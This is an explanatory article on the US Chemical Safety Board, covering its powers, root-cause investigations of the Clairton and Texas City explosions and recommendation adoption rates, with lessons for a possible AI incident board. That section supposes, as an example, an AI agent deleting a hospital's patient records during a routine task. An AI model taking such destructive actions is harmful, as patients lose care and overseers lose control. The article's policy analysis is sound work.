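# What an investigator without enforcement power can achieve, with lessons for an AI incident board

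## What is the Chemical Safety Board, and what is it allowed to do?

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, or Chemical Safety Board (CSB), is an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. After a serious fire, explosion or toxic release at a refinery, chemical plant or similar site, it looks for the causes, publishes a report and recommends changes to make another accident less likely. Nobody has to follow the recommendations, and the agency cannot fine a company, write a safety rule or order a plant to replace a valve. It opened on January 5, 1998 (CSB, 2023), and its *Directory* page now gives a total of 1,059 recommendations.

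One of the board's latest cases is an explosion on August 11, 2025, at the U.S. Steel coke works in Clairton, Pennsylvania. That day, a supervisor decided to test a valve on a pipe carrying coke oven gas, which is toxic and highly flammable. Residue sometimes stopped these valves from closing fully, so contractors pumped in pressurized water to wash the valve's seats. Both of the valve's gates were shut or nearly shut, which trapped the water inside. The pressure rose until the cast-iron valve, which dated from 1953, burst. Within minutes the escaping gas exploded. According to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report* (2026), the explosion killed two people, injured 11 and did an estimated $52.5 million in damage.

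The CSB looks beyond the immediate cause of an accident for a root cause, meaning an underlying condition, often in management, design or regulation, whose correction would prevent a class of accidents. At Clairton, a valve burst after employees pumped water into it. Employees had washed valves with water for at least three years without a written procedure, and the company had placed control rooms and a break room less than 20 feet above the gas piping. A new valve would have prevented this explosion, but moving the buildings would also protect people from future explosions, whatever their cause.

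CSB's *Board Order 022* defines a recommendation as a "specific and measurable course of action directed to a specific party." Each recommendation has only one recipient. The board asked U.S. Steel, for example, to write a procedure for washing valve seats. Recipients can also be regulators, legislatures, trade associations, unions or the bodies that write technical standards. Under the order, staff should give priority to changes with national reach, such as new laws, regulations and industry standards, though the Clairton recommendations went to three companies: U.S. Steel, its contractor and Nippon Steel North America.

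The CSB's investigations are no-blame, meaning that the board looks for causes and ways to prevent accidents, and leaves it to others to decide who broke the law or owes damages. The Clairton announcement, for example, mentions the supervisor's decision but doesn't name the supervisor or hold anyone liable. The term "no-blame" can mislead, because the board can still embarrass a company badly. In the same announcement, the CSB's chair, Steve Owens, called the plant's safety management system "ineffective" and said the explosion should never have happened.

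### Why Congress wanted a separate investigator

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and a series of accidents in the United States followed between 1987 and 1989. Congress responded by creating the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. It also told two existing regulators, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), to write new accident-prevention rules.

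The country already had an accident investigator for transport, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), but its authority did not cover chemical plants, or even every rail car. Firehouse's *Chemical Safety Board Goes To Work* recounts that when a propane car exploded in Kingman, Arizona, in 1973, killing 11 firefighters and a civilian, the NTSB responded but could not investigate because the car was on a siding and not in transit.

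Congress modeled the new board on the NTSB. In 1926 Congress gave the Commerce Department the job of investigating air crashes, and in 1967 the NTSB took it over as an agency within the new Department of Transportation. Congress moved the NTSB out of the department in 1974. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* quotes Congress's reasoning that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from every other agency. The department's own rules and operations affect safety, so an honest investigator may have to criticize the department. The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, but it does not impose safety requirements on the industry.

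The Senate committee that drafted the legislation for the chemical board applied this reasoning to EPA and OSHA. In the U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History*, the committee argued that an agency that both writes rules and investigates accidents is unlikely to admit quickly that its rules were too weak. It also observed that investigators with both jobs tend to concentrate on violations, because they can act on those, and neglect causes that involved no violation. The new board was to take an "all cause" approach instead, investigating every contributing circumstance that somebody could change.

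The committee also wanted to push EPA to act. The amendments gave EPA authority to require accident prevention, but the committee doubted that EPA would use it if left alone. It wanted an independent group of experts to put proposals to EPA and oblige it to answer in public, an arrangement it called "organizational tension." The committee preferred this to writing deadlines and lists of hazards into the law, because it thought that much detail might be counterproductive so early on. The original bill would have let the heads of EPA and the Labor Department choose four of the board's five members between them. The committee removed that provision and gave all the appointments to the president, subject to Senate confirmation.

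### The late start

Congress created the board in 1990 but did not fund it. President George H. W. Bush appointed three members, but they had no agency to run. In *Chemical safety board*, a column for the Oil & Gas Journal, Crow (1998) attributed the delay largely to the Clinton administration, which argued that the board would duplicate the work of EPA and OSHA. The members were still asking for funding in January 1997. In the CSB's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), they requested $7 million and 29 staff, and proposed that their five-year terms begin only when the money arrived.

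By then, a 1995 explosion in New Jersey had weakened the case against the board. The explosion killed five workers, other agencies' investigations stalled, and unions, community groups, the state's governor and a senator pressed for funding. In the fall of 1997, a coalition of 79 environmental, labor and health groups joined them. Crow reports that the coalition argued chemical manufacturers were reluctant to give accident information to the agencies that regulated them. The manufacturers' trade association welcomed the board as a better way to get timely and independent analysis of accidents. Congress appropriated $4 million, and Clinton signed the funding into law at the start of November, according to *National Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Created* (1997), an announcement by the Environmental Defense Fund, which had lobbied for the funding.

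Crow also wrote that the Transportation Department had often ignored the NTSB's recommendations, but that EPA and OSHA would probably be more receptive to the new board's.

### What the statute allows

The board's powers come from one paragraph of the Clean Air Act, 42 U.S.C. 7412(r)(6), reprinted in the CSB's *Legislative Authority*. The paragraph requires the board to investigate any accidental release that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage, and to report publicly on the cause or probable cause.

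The board's investigators may enter an accident site after showing credentials and a written notice. They may then do whatever a proper investigation needs, including inspecting records, equipment and controls and taking samples. Employees and their representatives have the same right to take part as they have in an OSHA inspection.

The board can also compel people to provide information. It may hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and issue subpoenas, which are court-enforceable orders to testify or hand over evidence. It may order any company that makes, processes, handles or stores extremely hazardous substances to answer written questions by a set date. If a plant's owner ignores a request for information, the board's chair or EPA can enforce it with the same legal tools EPA uses for its own requests. These powers apply only to gathering evidence, and the CSB cannot force anyone to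 make the changes it recommends.

Companies can ask the board to keep a record confidential if publication would substantially harm their competitive position. The board decides each request case by case. The protection does not cover data on the chemical release, and the board cannot use it to withhold anything from Congress.

Once the board has adopted a report, no other agency and no court may review it. No official may require the board to get approval for its recommendations, testimony or budget requests before Congress sees them. The statute also bars the use of the board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages. The board may study a hazard before any accident has happened, if there is evidence of it.

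### What it lacks, and who has it

The General Accounting Office, which works for Congress, found in *Chemical Safety Board* (2000) that the board had "no enforcement authority and a very limited regulatory role." That role is limited to making rules that require companies to report accidental releases, and EPA enforces those rules. The board cannot make safety rules, impose fines or order a company to change how it runs a plant.

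EPA and OSHA have those powers, which Congress deliberately kept separate from the CSB's work. EPA's chemical accident rules protect the public and the environment around a plant. They require sites that hold more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance to assess what a release could do, including in the worst case, and to run a prevention program. OSHA protects the workers inside. Its rules include the process safety management standard, its main regulation against fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle dangerous chemicals.

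| | CSB | EPA | OSHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern after an accident | Why it happened | Breaches of environmental law | Breaches of workplace safety law |
| Can compel evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can write safety rules | No, only a rule on reporting releases | Yes | Yes |
| Can seek or impose penalties | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can require a plant to make changes | No | Yes | Yes |

The two kinds of work can happen at the same time. A tank failure at the Nippon Dynawave mill in Longview, Washington, killed 11 workers on May 26, 2026. In November, agencies were still investigating, and work to dismantle the tank and preserve evidence continued as a state safety compliance deadline approached, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Nippon Dynawave Details Probe into Fatal Longview Mill Incident* (2026).

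When the CSB sends EPA or the Secretary of Labor a recommendation on accidental releases, the statute requires a formal written response within 180 days. They must say whether they will start making a rule or issue an order, in full or in part, or whether they decline. They may lawfully refuse, but they must give reasons for refusing, for doing only part of what the board asked, or for doing it on a slower schedule. The U.S. Senate committee expected EPA to carry out most recommendations in good time, and relied on the need to explain a refusal to overcome what it called "regulatory inertia." The committee's draft set no deadline for the Labor Department, but the law as enacted gives both 180 days.

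The statute does not require companies, trade associations or standards bodies to respond, but the CSB expects them to send either a plan with a timetable or a refusal with reasons. If they don't reply within 90 days, staff send another letter.

### Members, staff and money

By law, the president chooses the board's five members, who each serve for five years once the Senate has approved them. They must have technical standing and knowledge in a relevant field, such as accident reconstruction, safety engineering, human factors or toxicology. The president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. One member serves as chair and runs the agency from day to day, while the whole board votes on reports and recommendations. Only two of the five seats were filled in May 2026, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management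 Challenges* (2026), so a disagreement between the two members would produce a tied vote and no action.

The CSB is small. It has approximately 40 staff, according to an undated agency fact sheet, and about half are investigators with backgrounds in engineering, chemistry, law and human factors. Its budget is about $14 million a year, although the president proposed no funding for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, according to the CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027*. The agency selects several major accidents a year for full investigation. By comparison, the NTSB adopted 1,436 investigation reports in 2025.

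### From chemical accidents to AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. For example, an AI agent might delete a hospital's patient records during a routine task, causing patients to miss treatment. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as when the agent issues the delete command but an engineer cancels it in time. Only some definitions of an AI incident include near misses.

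The choice affects what an investigator can do. The CSB's statute requires it to investigate a release that could have caused many deaths or injuries among the public, even if it caused none. But as the law is worded, the CSB has a right to enter a site only where a release has already killed or seriously injured someone or done substantial damage. An AI board governed by the same wording might have to investigate a near miss without having the right to enter the building where it happened.

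The case for an AI incident board, a public body that would investigate AI incidents and make recommendations, resembles the Senate committee's case for the CSB. When an AI system causes harm, its developer usually holds most of the evidence and largely decides how much of it to publish. Developers are subject to few binding safety rules, so an inquiry that looked only for violations could miss most of what went wrong. Companies training similar systems could also use the findings if someone outside the first company established them and made them public. Legislators have drafted bills to create such a board, but the United States has none as of December 2026. The CSB can send recommendations to EPA or the Labor Department, which must answer and can turn them into binding rules. No federal agency yet has comparable authority over the companies that train the most capable AI models, so creating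 a board without also creating a regulator would copy only half of the arrangement for chemical safety.

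## How does the board find the root causes of an accident?

The CSB begins an investigation when it hears of a release. For its first 22 years, the board had no rule requiring companies to report releases, although Congress had told it in 1990 to write one. Staff searched the news and read reports that companies made to the National Response Center, a federal hotline for spills. In 2004 and 2008, government watchdogs urged the board to write the rule. In 2009 it asked for public comment on four possible designs, but it took ten more years to propose a rule. Environmental groups sued in 2017, according to the legal news site JD Supra, and in February 2019 a federal judge ordered the board to finish the rule within 12 months.

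The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Accidental Release Reporting* (2020), a rule that took effect on March 23, 2020, requires a plant's owner or operator to report any release serious enough for the board to investigate within eight hours. The first report is short and includes contact details, a basic description, the chemical's registry number and a few other facts if the company knows them by then. The board uses the report to decide whether it has jurisdiction and whether to send a team.

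The agency had received 609 reports by the end of February 2026, or about 100 a year, according to Safety+Health's *‘Safety can’t depend on a badge color’*. Of these, 334 involved serious injuries and 92 involved deaths. Before the rule, staff had logged 1,923 accidents involving a death or hospitalization between January 2009 and July 2019, or about 180 a year. The drop suggests that somebody should check whether companies are failing to report accidents. It doesn't prove that they are, because staff built the older list largely from first-day news stories, and the board cautioned that it was not a statistically valid count.

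The U.S. Chemical Safety Board is far too small to investigate even 100 accidents a year. The *CSB FY 2022-2026 Strategic Plan* commits it to reviewing every reported incident and investigating those likely to produce recommendations that protect the public, so the cases it investigates are not a representative sample of chemical accidents. The board also publishes short summaries of other incidents, which can reveal patterns that a single case would not. For example, in two 2025 accidents, in Martinez, California, and Freeport, Texas, contract workers took apart the wrong piece of equipment.

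### Collecting the evidence

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Board Order 040 Investigations Program* (2017) puts one investigator in charge of the team. Under the order, the agency's lawyers help draft agreements with the company on preserving evidence and controlling the site, and the team photographs the scene, takes chemical samples and secures broken equipment.

Investigators interview witnesses as early as they can, because memories fade and change. The law firm FBT Gibbons, in *What to Expect When the Chemical Safety Board Shows Up*, tells plant owners that the board need not share what their employees say. Investigators usually ask for interviews and documents before they issue subpoenas, and companies have sometimes disputed access. Independent laboratories test the samples and equipment, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *About the CSB*. Where workers have a union,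 its representatives can join site visits and help plan the tests. The team also reads the relevant laws and industry standards to see whether the company complied and whether the rules have gaps.

The investigation of the Clairton coke works explosion, which the board finished in August 2026, is a good example of current practice. The main evidence was the burst valve, which investigators put through the same tests as an identical valve that had survived on the neighboring battery of ovens. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Coke Oven Gas Explosion at U.S. Steel Clairton Coke Works* (2026), ultrasonic measurements showed no significant thinning from corrosion, and a magnetic test found no sign of an earlier crack. The two valves had the same thickness and overall shape. That left excess pressure as the explanation, which was consistent with the clean, sudden fracture.

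The investigators could not establish the pressure in the valve, which had no gauge. Workers remembered running the pump truck's engine at 3,000 revolutions per minute in third gear, but investigators did not convert that into a pressure. They relied on the fact that a piston pump with a blocked outlet can produce far more than the 50 pounds per square inch the valve was rated for. No camera covered the basement where the crew was working, so the board calls its account of the valve's last minutes the "likely" sequence.

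The board can also publish findings before it finishes an investigation. Seven weeks after the Clairton explosion, it released an update (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2025). In December 2025 it made two early recommendations because U.S. Steel was already rebuilding (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, *CSB Issues Interim Safety Recommendations to U.S. Steel Clairton Coke Works*, 2025). The company planned to move workers to a building about 100 feet away, which it said the explosion had not physically affected. People who had been in that building told investigators that the blast blew out the windows and threw one of them from his chair. The board asked U.S. Steel to study the location of every occupied building at the plant.

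The team's draft goes through internal and external review. If staff can't agree on a point of substance, the executive director sends the board a summary of both views with a proposed resolution. The members then vote, either in writing or at a public meeting. Both sitting members approved the Clairton report in writing on August 3, 2026, according to *Board Action Report* by the agency's acting general counsel (Messer, 2026).

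### Four ways to arrange the evidence

Board Order 040 requires a "formal causal analysis", such as a logic tree or an AcciMap. Investigators usually need a timeline first. At Clairton, the crew lowered the valve's gates while pumping in water. The valve broke, and over the next minute or two workers who smelled gas warned others. One of them radioed an order to evacuate, and 24 seconds later the gas exploded. Three people on top of the ovens heard the call and ran toward the danger. A timeline like this shows where to look for causes, though it doesn't explain the accident by itself. Here, workers had so little time to escape that the location and strength of the buildings mattered a great deal.

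A logic tree, or fault tree, starts with the harm and works backward. Each branch asks what had to be true for the event above it to happen. A simplified tree for Clairton would look like this:

- **An explosion kills two workers.** This needed all of the following:
  - Gas escaped, because the valve broke. Either:
    - corrosion or an old crack had weakened it (tests found neither), or
    - water pressure exceeded its strength, which needed a running pump *and* closed gates *and* nothing to limit the pressure.
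  - The gas reached something hot enough to ignite it.
  - People were in or near buildings that could not withstand the blast.

The "and" branches are conditions that had to occur together, so removing any one would have prevented the deaths. The "or" branches are rival explanations, and investigators use evidence to rule them out.

Investigators use barrier analysis to identify protections that should have stood between the hazard and the people. It can reveal missing precautions, which a timeline omits because it lists only events. The CSB did something similar at Clairton when it compared the job with a national standard for cleaning gas pipes.

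| Barrier | State on the day |
|---|---|
| Written procedure | None for washing valves with water |
| Hazard analysis | The contractor's analysis covered its usual tasks, but not the danger of connecting a pump to a gas system |
| Protection against excess pressure | None |
| Clearing the area | Nobody told or moved workers who had no part in the job |
| Safe buildings | Ordinary construction, less than 20 feet above the gas pipes |

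An AcciMap sorts causes by level, with equipment at the bottom and government at the top, and draws arrows to show how conditions at one level shaped those below. Without the arrows, a map of Clairton might read:

| Level | Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | OSHA exempted coke oven gas used as fuel from its process safety rule in 1992, then reversed itself in 2013 | OSHA's letters |
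| Company | U.S. Steel went on treating the gas as exempt | Its letters to the CSB |
| Plant management | Managers rejected a 2003 recommendation to study where buildings stood | Their written reply |
| Job | A supervisor directed the washing without a procedure | Interviews and company documents |
| Equipment | The closed gates trapped water inside brittle cast iron | Tests on the valve |

### When to stop asking why

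None of these tools determines where an investigator should stop. In BIC Magazine's trade page on the board, *CSB U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, a root cause can be any factor whose absence would have prevented the accident. That test is much too broad, because it would include the invention of the gate valve in any accident that could not have happened without one.

In practice, investigators stop tracing causes when the evidence runs out or when they reach a condition that some organization could change to prevent a whole class of accidents. The second rule suits a board that must address each recommendation to a named recipient. But it requires judging who could reasonably change what, and competent teams can disagree about that.

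An investigation that stops too early can leave workers in danger, as one at U.S. Steel did. In 2010, an explosion of the same gas at the same plant injured 20 people. The company's investigators concentrated on the crew's attempt to open a pipe before shutting off the gas, and the company wrote new rules for isolating pipes. The investigators did not ask whether people should be working in buildings so close to the gas, and two workers died in 2025 because they were that close.

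The CSB went further than that. It found that U.S. Steel had been relying on a withdrawn OSHA letter and that the plant's process safety manager had never heard of the 2013 reversal. It could also have asked why OSHA had not made sure that a plant of this size knew about the change, but it did not. It made no recommendation to OSHA and instead asked the company to manage the hazard whether or not a rule required it. It also said that a widely used engineering standard was unclear about cast iron, but explicitly declined to make a recommendation to the body that writes it. In its formal conclusion, the CSB gave an overpressurized valve as "the cause" and the management failures as contributing factors. An investigator could use the same facts to defend a different division between cause and contributing factors.

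### Texas City

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) traced the chain of causes much higher after the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on March 23, 2005, which killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion. According to the board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), its investigators arrived the next morning and eventually held 370 interviews and reviewed over 30,000 documents. Some evidence was already lost when they arrived, because rescuers had moved debris to reach victims and people making the plant safe had turned valves without recording it. Benzene vapor kept the team out of the damaged unit until April 1.

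The unit made ingredients for high-octane gasoline. A crew was restarting its 170-foot tower, which separated light hydrocarbons from heavy ones, after maintenance. The written procedure called for liquid to flow out of the bottom to storage, but the operator at the control board kept the outlet valve closed because he believed he had been told not to send heavy liquid to the storage tanks. For more than three hours, the crew pumped flammable liquid into the tower and took almost none out.

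The operator had no good way to see this. The level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower, and after the liquid rose above that span, the reading drifted downward. A backup alarm never sounded. Investigators later took the displayed readings from the control system's stored data and calculated the real levels.

| Time | Level on the display | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
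| Early morning | About 9 feet | 13 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

Just before 1 p.m., liquid finally began to leave through the outlet. This made things worse because the outgoing liquid was hot and passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the liquid coming in. The contents of the tower swelled and began to boil, and at 1:14 they spilled over the top into a pipe, even though the total amount in the tower was falling by then. The weight of liquid in the pipe forced open three relief valves. Almost 52,000 gallons poured toward a drum with a tall stack open to the air, and some of it shot out of the top of the stack. It evaporated into a flammable cloud, which an idling diesel pickup probably ignited.

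BP stressed that the explosion would not have happened if the crew had followed the procedure. This was true, but the CSB wanted to know why they hadn't followed it. Investigators retrieved the control data for all 19 startups of the tower since April 2000, including the last, and found that the crew had done roughly what crews usually did. In 15 of the startups, the liquid had risen beyond the gauge's range, and only one had stayed within the limits for both level and pressure. The level had passed the high alarm's threshold 65 times, while the low alarm had gone off only nine times. Operators explained that losing the liquid at the bottom could damage a furnace, so they kept the tower fuller than the procedure allowed. Management had investigated none of the earlier startups.

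This is some of the best evidence in the investigation, because it compares the day of the accident with other days. The comparison was possible only because the control system had kept five years of data. An investigator of AI incidents would depend just as heavily on what developers chose to log.

Interviews and work orders showed that people knew about several instrument faults before the startup. Operators had reported that the level gauge was inaccurate, but supervisors put off the repair because they decided there was too little time. The glass window for checking the level by eye had for years been too dirty to use. A supervisor stopped technicians from finishing their alarm checks, then initialed the form to say the checks were complete.

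Operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The CSB inferred that they were "likely" fatigued, and it was right to be cautious, because a work schedule can't show how tired a particular person was at noon. The evidence on staffing is firmer. One operator was watching three units, although a staffing assessment had recommended a second operator for every startup. The shift's only supervisor with experience of the unit left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and BP did not replace him. Investigators also considered distraction and ruled it out.

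The overfilled tower explains the explosion, but not why so many people died. All 15 people killed were contractors in or near office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum. Autopsies found that they died of blunt force trauma, probably from being hit by pieces of the trailers. Nobody in the area was needed for the startup. BP's safety review required managers to clear such people out first, but the coordinator responsible did not realize the review applied to this unit, and nobody carried it out.

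To examine the company's role, investigators worked mainly from audits, budgets and engineering records. BP had aimed to cut budgets by 25 percent in 1999 and by another 25 percent in 2005. The central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight. The most telling records concerned the stack, which had released flammable material in eight serious earlier incidents. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting it to a flare, which burns escaping gas safely, but the company chose something cheaper. That decision directly links saving money to the equipment that failed. The general budget cuts are linked less directly, through training, staffing and maintenance.

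The CSB also faulted BP's board of directors because no director was responsible for checking the company's program to prevent major accidents. BP had been reassured by the low rate of personal injuries at Texas City, but that rate mostly reflects everyday accidents, and a refinery can lower it while its tanks and valves decay. In the previous 30 years, 23 people had died at the site.

OSHA, the regulator, had inspected the refinery several times, mostly after deaths, but had carried out only one process safety inspection, according to CBS News' *Probe Of 2005 BP Blast Cites Lax Oversight*. Its national program concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates, the same poor measure BP was using. In 1992 OSHA had cited a similar stack at the refinery as unsafe, then withdrew the citation in a settlement. After the explosion it found 301 willful violations and fined BP $21 million, its largest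 fine until then.

The CSB acted on what it had learned about management before it finished its full report. On August 17, 2005, after two more serious accidents at the refinery, it issued an urgent recommendation that BP's board set up an independent panel to examine safety at all five of BP's US refineries. BP agreed, and chose former secretary of state James Baker to lead it. The panel, which did not investigate the causes of the explosion, reported in January 2007 that all five refineries had serious process safety problems and that BP relied too much on injury rates. Two months later, at a public meeting in Texas City, the CSB voted 5–0 to approve its own report (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2007), and industry guidance on trailers followed.

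### How far to trust the results

A common criticism of root cause analysis is that investigators already know the outcome. After an explosion, it is easy to pick out the warnings that mattered from the many that didn't. The CSB's reports contain many sentences of the form "had the company done X, the incident could have been prevented", and X looks more obvious after the accident than it did before.

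At Texas City, the board reconstructed what the operator could see, including a screen that showed the liquid leaving the unit but not the liquid entering it. BP's procedure did not tell him to compare the two flows, though that seems like an obvious precaution now. The board also looks for warnings that people wrote down before the accident, such as the 2002 proposal for a flare and the 2003 recommendation at Clairton. These show that someone recognized the danger at the time, but not how many other warnings the same managers were receiving or how many of those were not followed by an accident. The Texas City operators had seen towers overfilled for four or five years without an explosion, and they probably took this as evidence that overfilling was safe.

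Another criticism concerns where investigators stop looking for causes. BP and the CSB studied the same explosion, but BP stressed the broken procedure, while the CSB went on to examine the company's directors and OSHA. The CSB had borrowed its approach from the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. That board had warned that investigators often stop once they find the broken part and the person closest to the failure. The company then fixes the part, retrains the person and wrongly believes it has solved the problem.

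This is a good argument for going higher, but it doesn't establish how high to go. The CSB deals with the problem mostly through procedure. The lead investigator settles the scope in consultation with the board members, the executive director approves it, and reviewers can challenge the draft. The agency publishes its reasoning, which for Texas City included the full logic tree, but keeps the detailed protocol that investigators follow exempt from disclosure.

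The hardest criticism to answer is that accident investigations have no control group. The CSB studies plants that had accidents, picking the ones it expects to learn from, and rarely looks at plants with the same weaknesses and no accident. At Clairton it listed ten of its investigations in which damage to buildings had hurt people, with 35 deaths among them. These cases are a strong reason to worry about where buildings stand, but they don't show how many plants have badly placed buildings and have never had an explosion.

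Some causes need a comparison more than others. Investigators can tell without a control group that an ordinary break room directly above an exploding gas pipe is dangerous. For the valve, they could compare the surviving twin, and for the tower, they had 18 earlier startups. They had much less to compare for cost cutting and safety culture. The Baker panel came closest to providing a comparison. It found serious weaknesses at all five refineries, which supports the CSB's view that the trouble went beyond one crew or one site. But only one of the five had just suffered a disaster on this scale. Weak management may have made an explosion more likely at all of them, but this disaster also required the closed valve, the faulty gauge and the trailers.

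## How many of its recommendations are followed, and what does that number mean?

By late November 2026, the CSB had issued 1,061 recommendations and closed 932 of them, or 88 percent, leaving 129 open. The share was about the same in August, when the CSB had closed 927 of 1,054.

The CSB has closed 88 percent of its recommendations, which means that it has stopped tracking them, not that companies and regulators followed them all. The CSB's public answers to common questions list three kinds of closure in which the recipient did not do what the board asked. Yet the agency sometimes implies that closed recommendations were followed. The same page explains that the CSB considers a recommendation closed when it has evidence of "appropriate action," and the *Performance and Accountability Report* (2026) describes 902 recommendations as "successfully closed" by the end of September 2025.

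### What each status means

Board members vote to give each recommendation one of the nine statuses defined in Board Order 022. In January 2017, the CSB's *Recommendations Statistics* page showed how many of its 788 recommendations had each status.

| Status | Meaning | Number in January 2017 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, awaiting response or evaluation | The recipient has not sent a real answer, or the board has not finished judging it | 120 | Not yet |
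| Open, acceptable response | The recipient has a plan and a timetable that would satisfy the board | 52 | Not yet |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or has not replied in 270 days, but the board thinks it can still persuade them | 17 | No |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient did what the board asked | 501 | Yes |
| Closed, acceptable alternative action | The recipient did something else that the board accepted | 8 | Yes |
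| Closed, exceeds recommended action | The recipient did more than the board asked | 14 | Yes |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient refused, never replied or took too long, and the board gave up | 23 | No |
| Closed, no longer applicable | Events overtook the recommendation, for example because the plant shut | 44 | No |
| Closed, reconsidered or superseded | The board agreed that the recommendation was mistaken or unnecessary, or replaced it | 9 | No |

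Some of these categories are looser than they sound. Under the order, an acceptable alternative needs to meet only a majority of the board's objectives, a detail missing from the public explanation. The board can also use this status when some other organization did the work. "No longer applicable" can mean that the plant in question has burned down, but it can also cover a recommendation that depended on another one that nobody carried out. When the board reconsiders a recommendation because the recipient showed that it was infeasible, it would be unfair to blame the recipient, but the recommendation still changed nothing.

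### From the share closed to the adoption rate

The adoption rate is the share of recommendations on which the recipient did what the board asked, or something the board accepted as equivalent. The 2017 figures are enough to calculate it:

1. Recipients had adopted 501 + 8 + 14 = 523 recommendations.
2. The board had closed another 23 + 44 + 9 = 76 without adoption.
3. Together these make 599 closed recommendations, and 599 ÷ 788 = 76 percent.
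4. The adoption rate was 523 ÷ 788 = 66 percent.

So the adoption rate was about ten percentage points below the share closed. It could also still rise, because 189 recommendations were open and some were too new for anyone to have acted on them. The final rate for the same 788 recommendations could be anywhere from 66 percent, if recipients adopted none of the open ones, to 90 percent, if they adopted them all.

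Outright refusal looks rare in these data. The board had closed only 23 recommendations as unacceptable and had rated 17 more that were still open as unacceptable, together 5 percent of the total. In most of the 76 closures without adoption, events had overtaken the recommendation.

The CSB's headline statistics now show only the open and closed totals, and its *Recommendation Statuses* page puts the details in a spreadsheet. The totals still allow a rough estimate of the current rate. Between January 2017 and November 2026 the CSB closed another 333 recommendations. At least four of these were failures. They were all four of the recommendations made to AL Solutions, which had had a fatal dust explosion, and the CSB closed them as unacceptable in October 2020. If recipients adopted the other 329, and no earlier failure later became a success, they have adopted 852 out of 1,061, or 80 percent.

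A lower estimate uses the CSB's *Fiscal Year 2020 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (2022), which covers the 156 recommendations closed from October 2014 through September 2019. Recipients had not implemented 45 of them, so they had adopted 71 percent. If the same share applies to all 333 later closures, the current adoption rate is 72 percent.

The true figure is probably nearer to 80 than to 72, because recently closed recommendations seem to have been adopted more often. *Review* (Coyle, 2026), a post on a blog about chemical facility security, lists nine closures from January 20, 2026, and the board rated all nine as adopted. Coyle also covered rounds of closures in June 2025, September 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, which add 17 recommendations, all rated as adopted.

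Neither percentage is a good measure of the board's performance in a given year, because both fall when it issues new recommendations. If the board stopped investigating accidents, it could eventually close every recommendation. From January 2017 to October 2020, it issued only 53 recommendations and closed 109, and the share closed rose from 76 to 84 percent. It then started to clear a large backlog of unfinished investigations, which produced many new recommendations. By early 2024, according to the CSB's *FY 2025 Budget Request*, the share had slipped to 83 percent, even though the board had closed more than a hundred more recommendations. In Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned*, the agency's director of recommendations, Chuck Barbee, acknowledges that "our numbers get better" when it closes more recommendations than it issues.

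### Which kinds of recommendations succeed

Of the 156 recommendations in the follow-up report, 57 went to governments (27 federal, 14 state and 16 local), 56 to companies or individual plants, and 35 to trade associations, professional organizations and standards bodies. Unions, universities and one advocacy group received the other eight. The report does not give adoption rates by type of recipient, but it has enough information to work out rates by type of request. Staff first set aside the 45 failures, then the successful recommendations on regulations, on industry guidance and standards, and on communication, and counted each group. Subtracting those counts from the totals gives the following results, assuming that staff used the same categories throughout.

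| What the board asked for | Closed | Adopted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new or changed regulation | 31 | 18 | 58% |
| Industry guidance or a voluntary standard | 34 | 28 | 82% |
| A warning or other communication | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Everything else, mostly changes inside companies | 87 | 61 | 70% |

Governments were the least likely to follow the board's recommendations, and the table probably overstates how often they do, because it covers only closed recommendations and the board lets those to regulators and legislatures stay open longest. In 2006, for example, the board asked OSHA for a rule on combustible dust. ISHN's *CSB* (2014), an article in a workplace safety magazine, noted that OSHA still had not written one eight years later.

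The 70 percent for "everything else" is harder to interpret because some of the 26 failures may not have been refusals. About two-thirds of the recommendations in that group were for a company to change its policies or repair a site, and companies sometimes close plants or go out of business, which rarely happens with regulators.

Regulations and standards seem to last once they are written. Staff checked the 18 regulatory recommendations and the 28 on guidance and standards, and found all 46 still in effect. They could learn about changes inside organizations only by asking, so they sent questionnaires to nine recipients about 22 recommendations. They stopped at nine because federal paperwork rules require special approval to survey ten. Eight recipients replied and reported that 15 of their 18 recommendations were still in effect. One of the other three had lapsed because the plant had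 closed. The ninth recipient, Chevron, had received the remaining four recommendations and declined to take part.

The staff concluded that CSB recommendations generally remain in effect. That is reasonable for rules and standards, which anyone can look up. It is less well supported for companies, because the evidence comes from eight organizations reporting on themselves, and the staff had picked the recommendations for their importance rather than at random.

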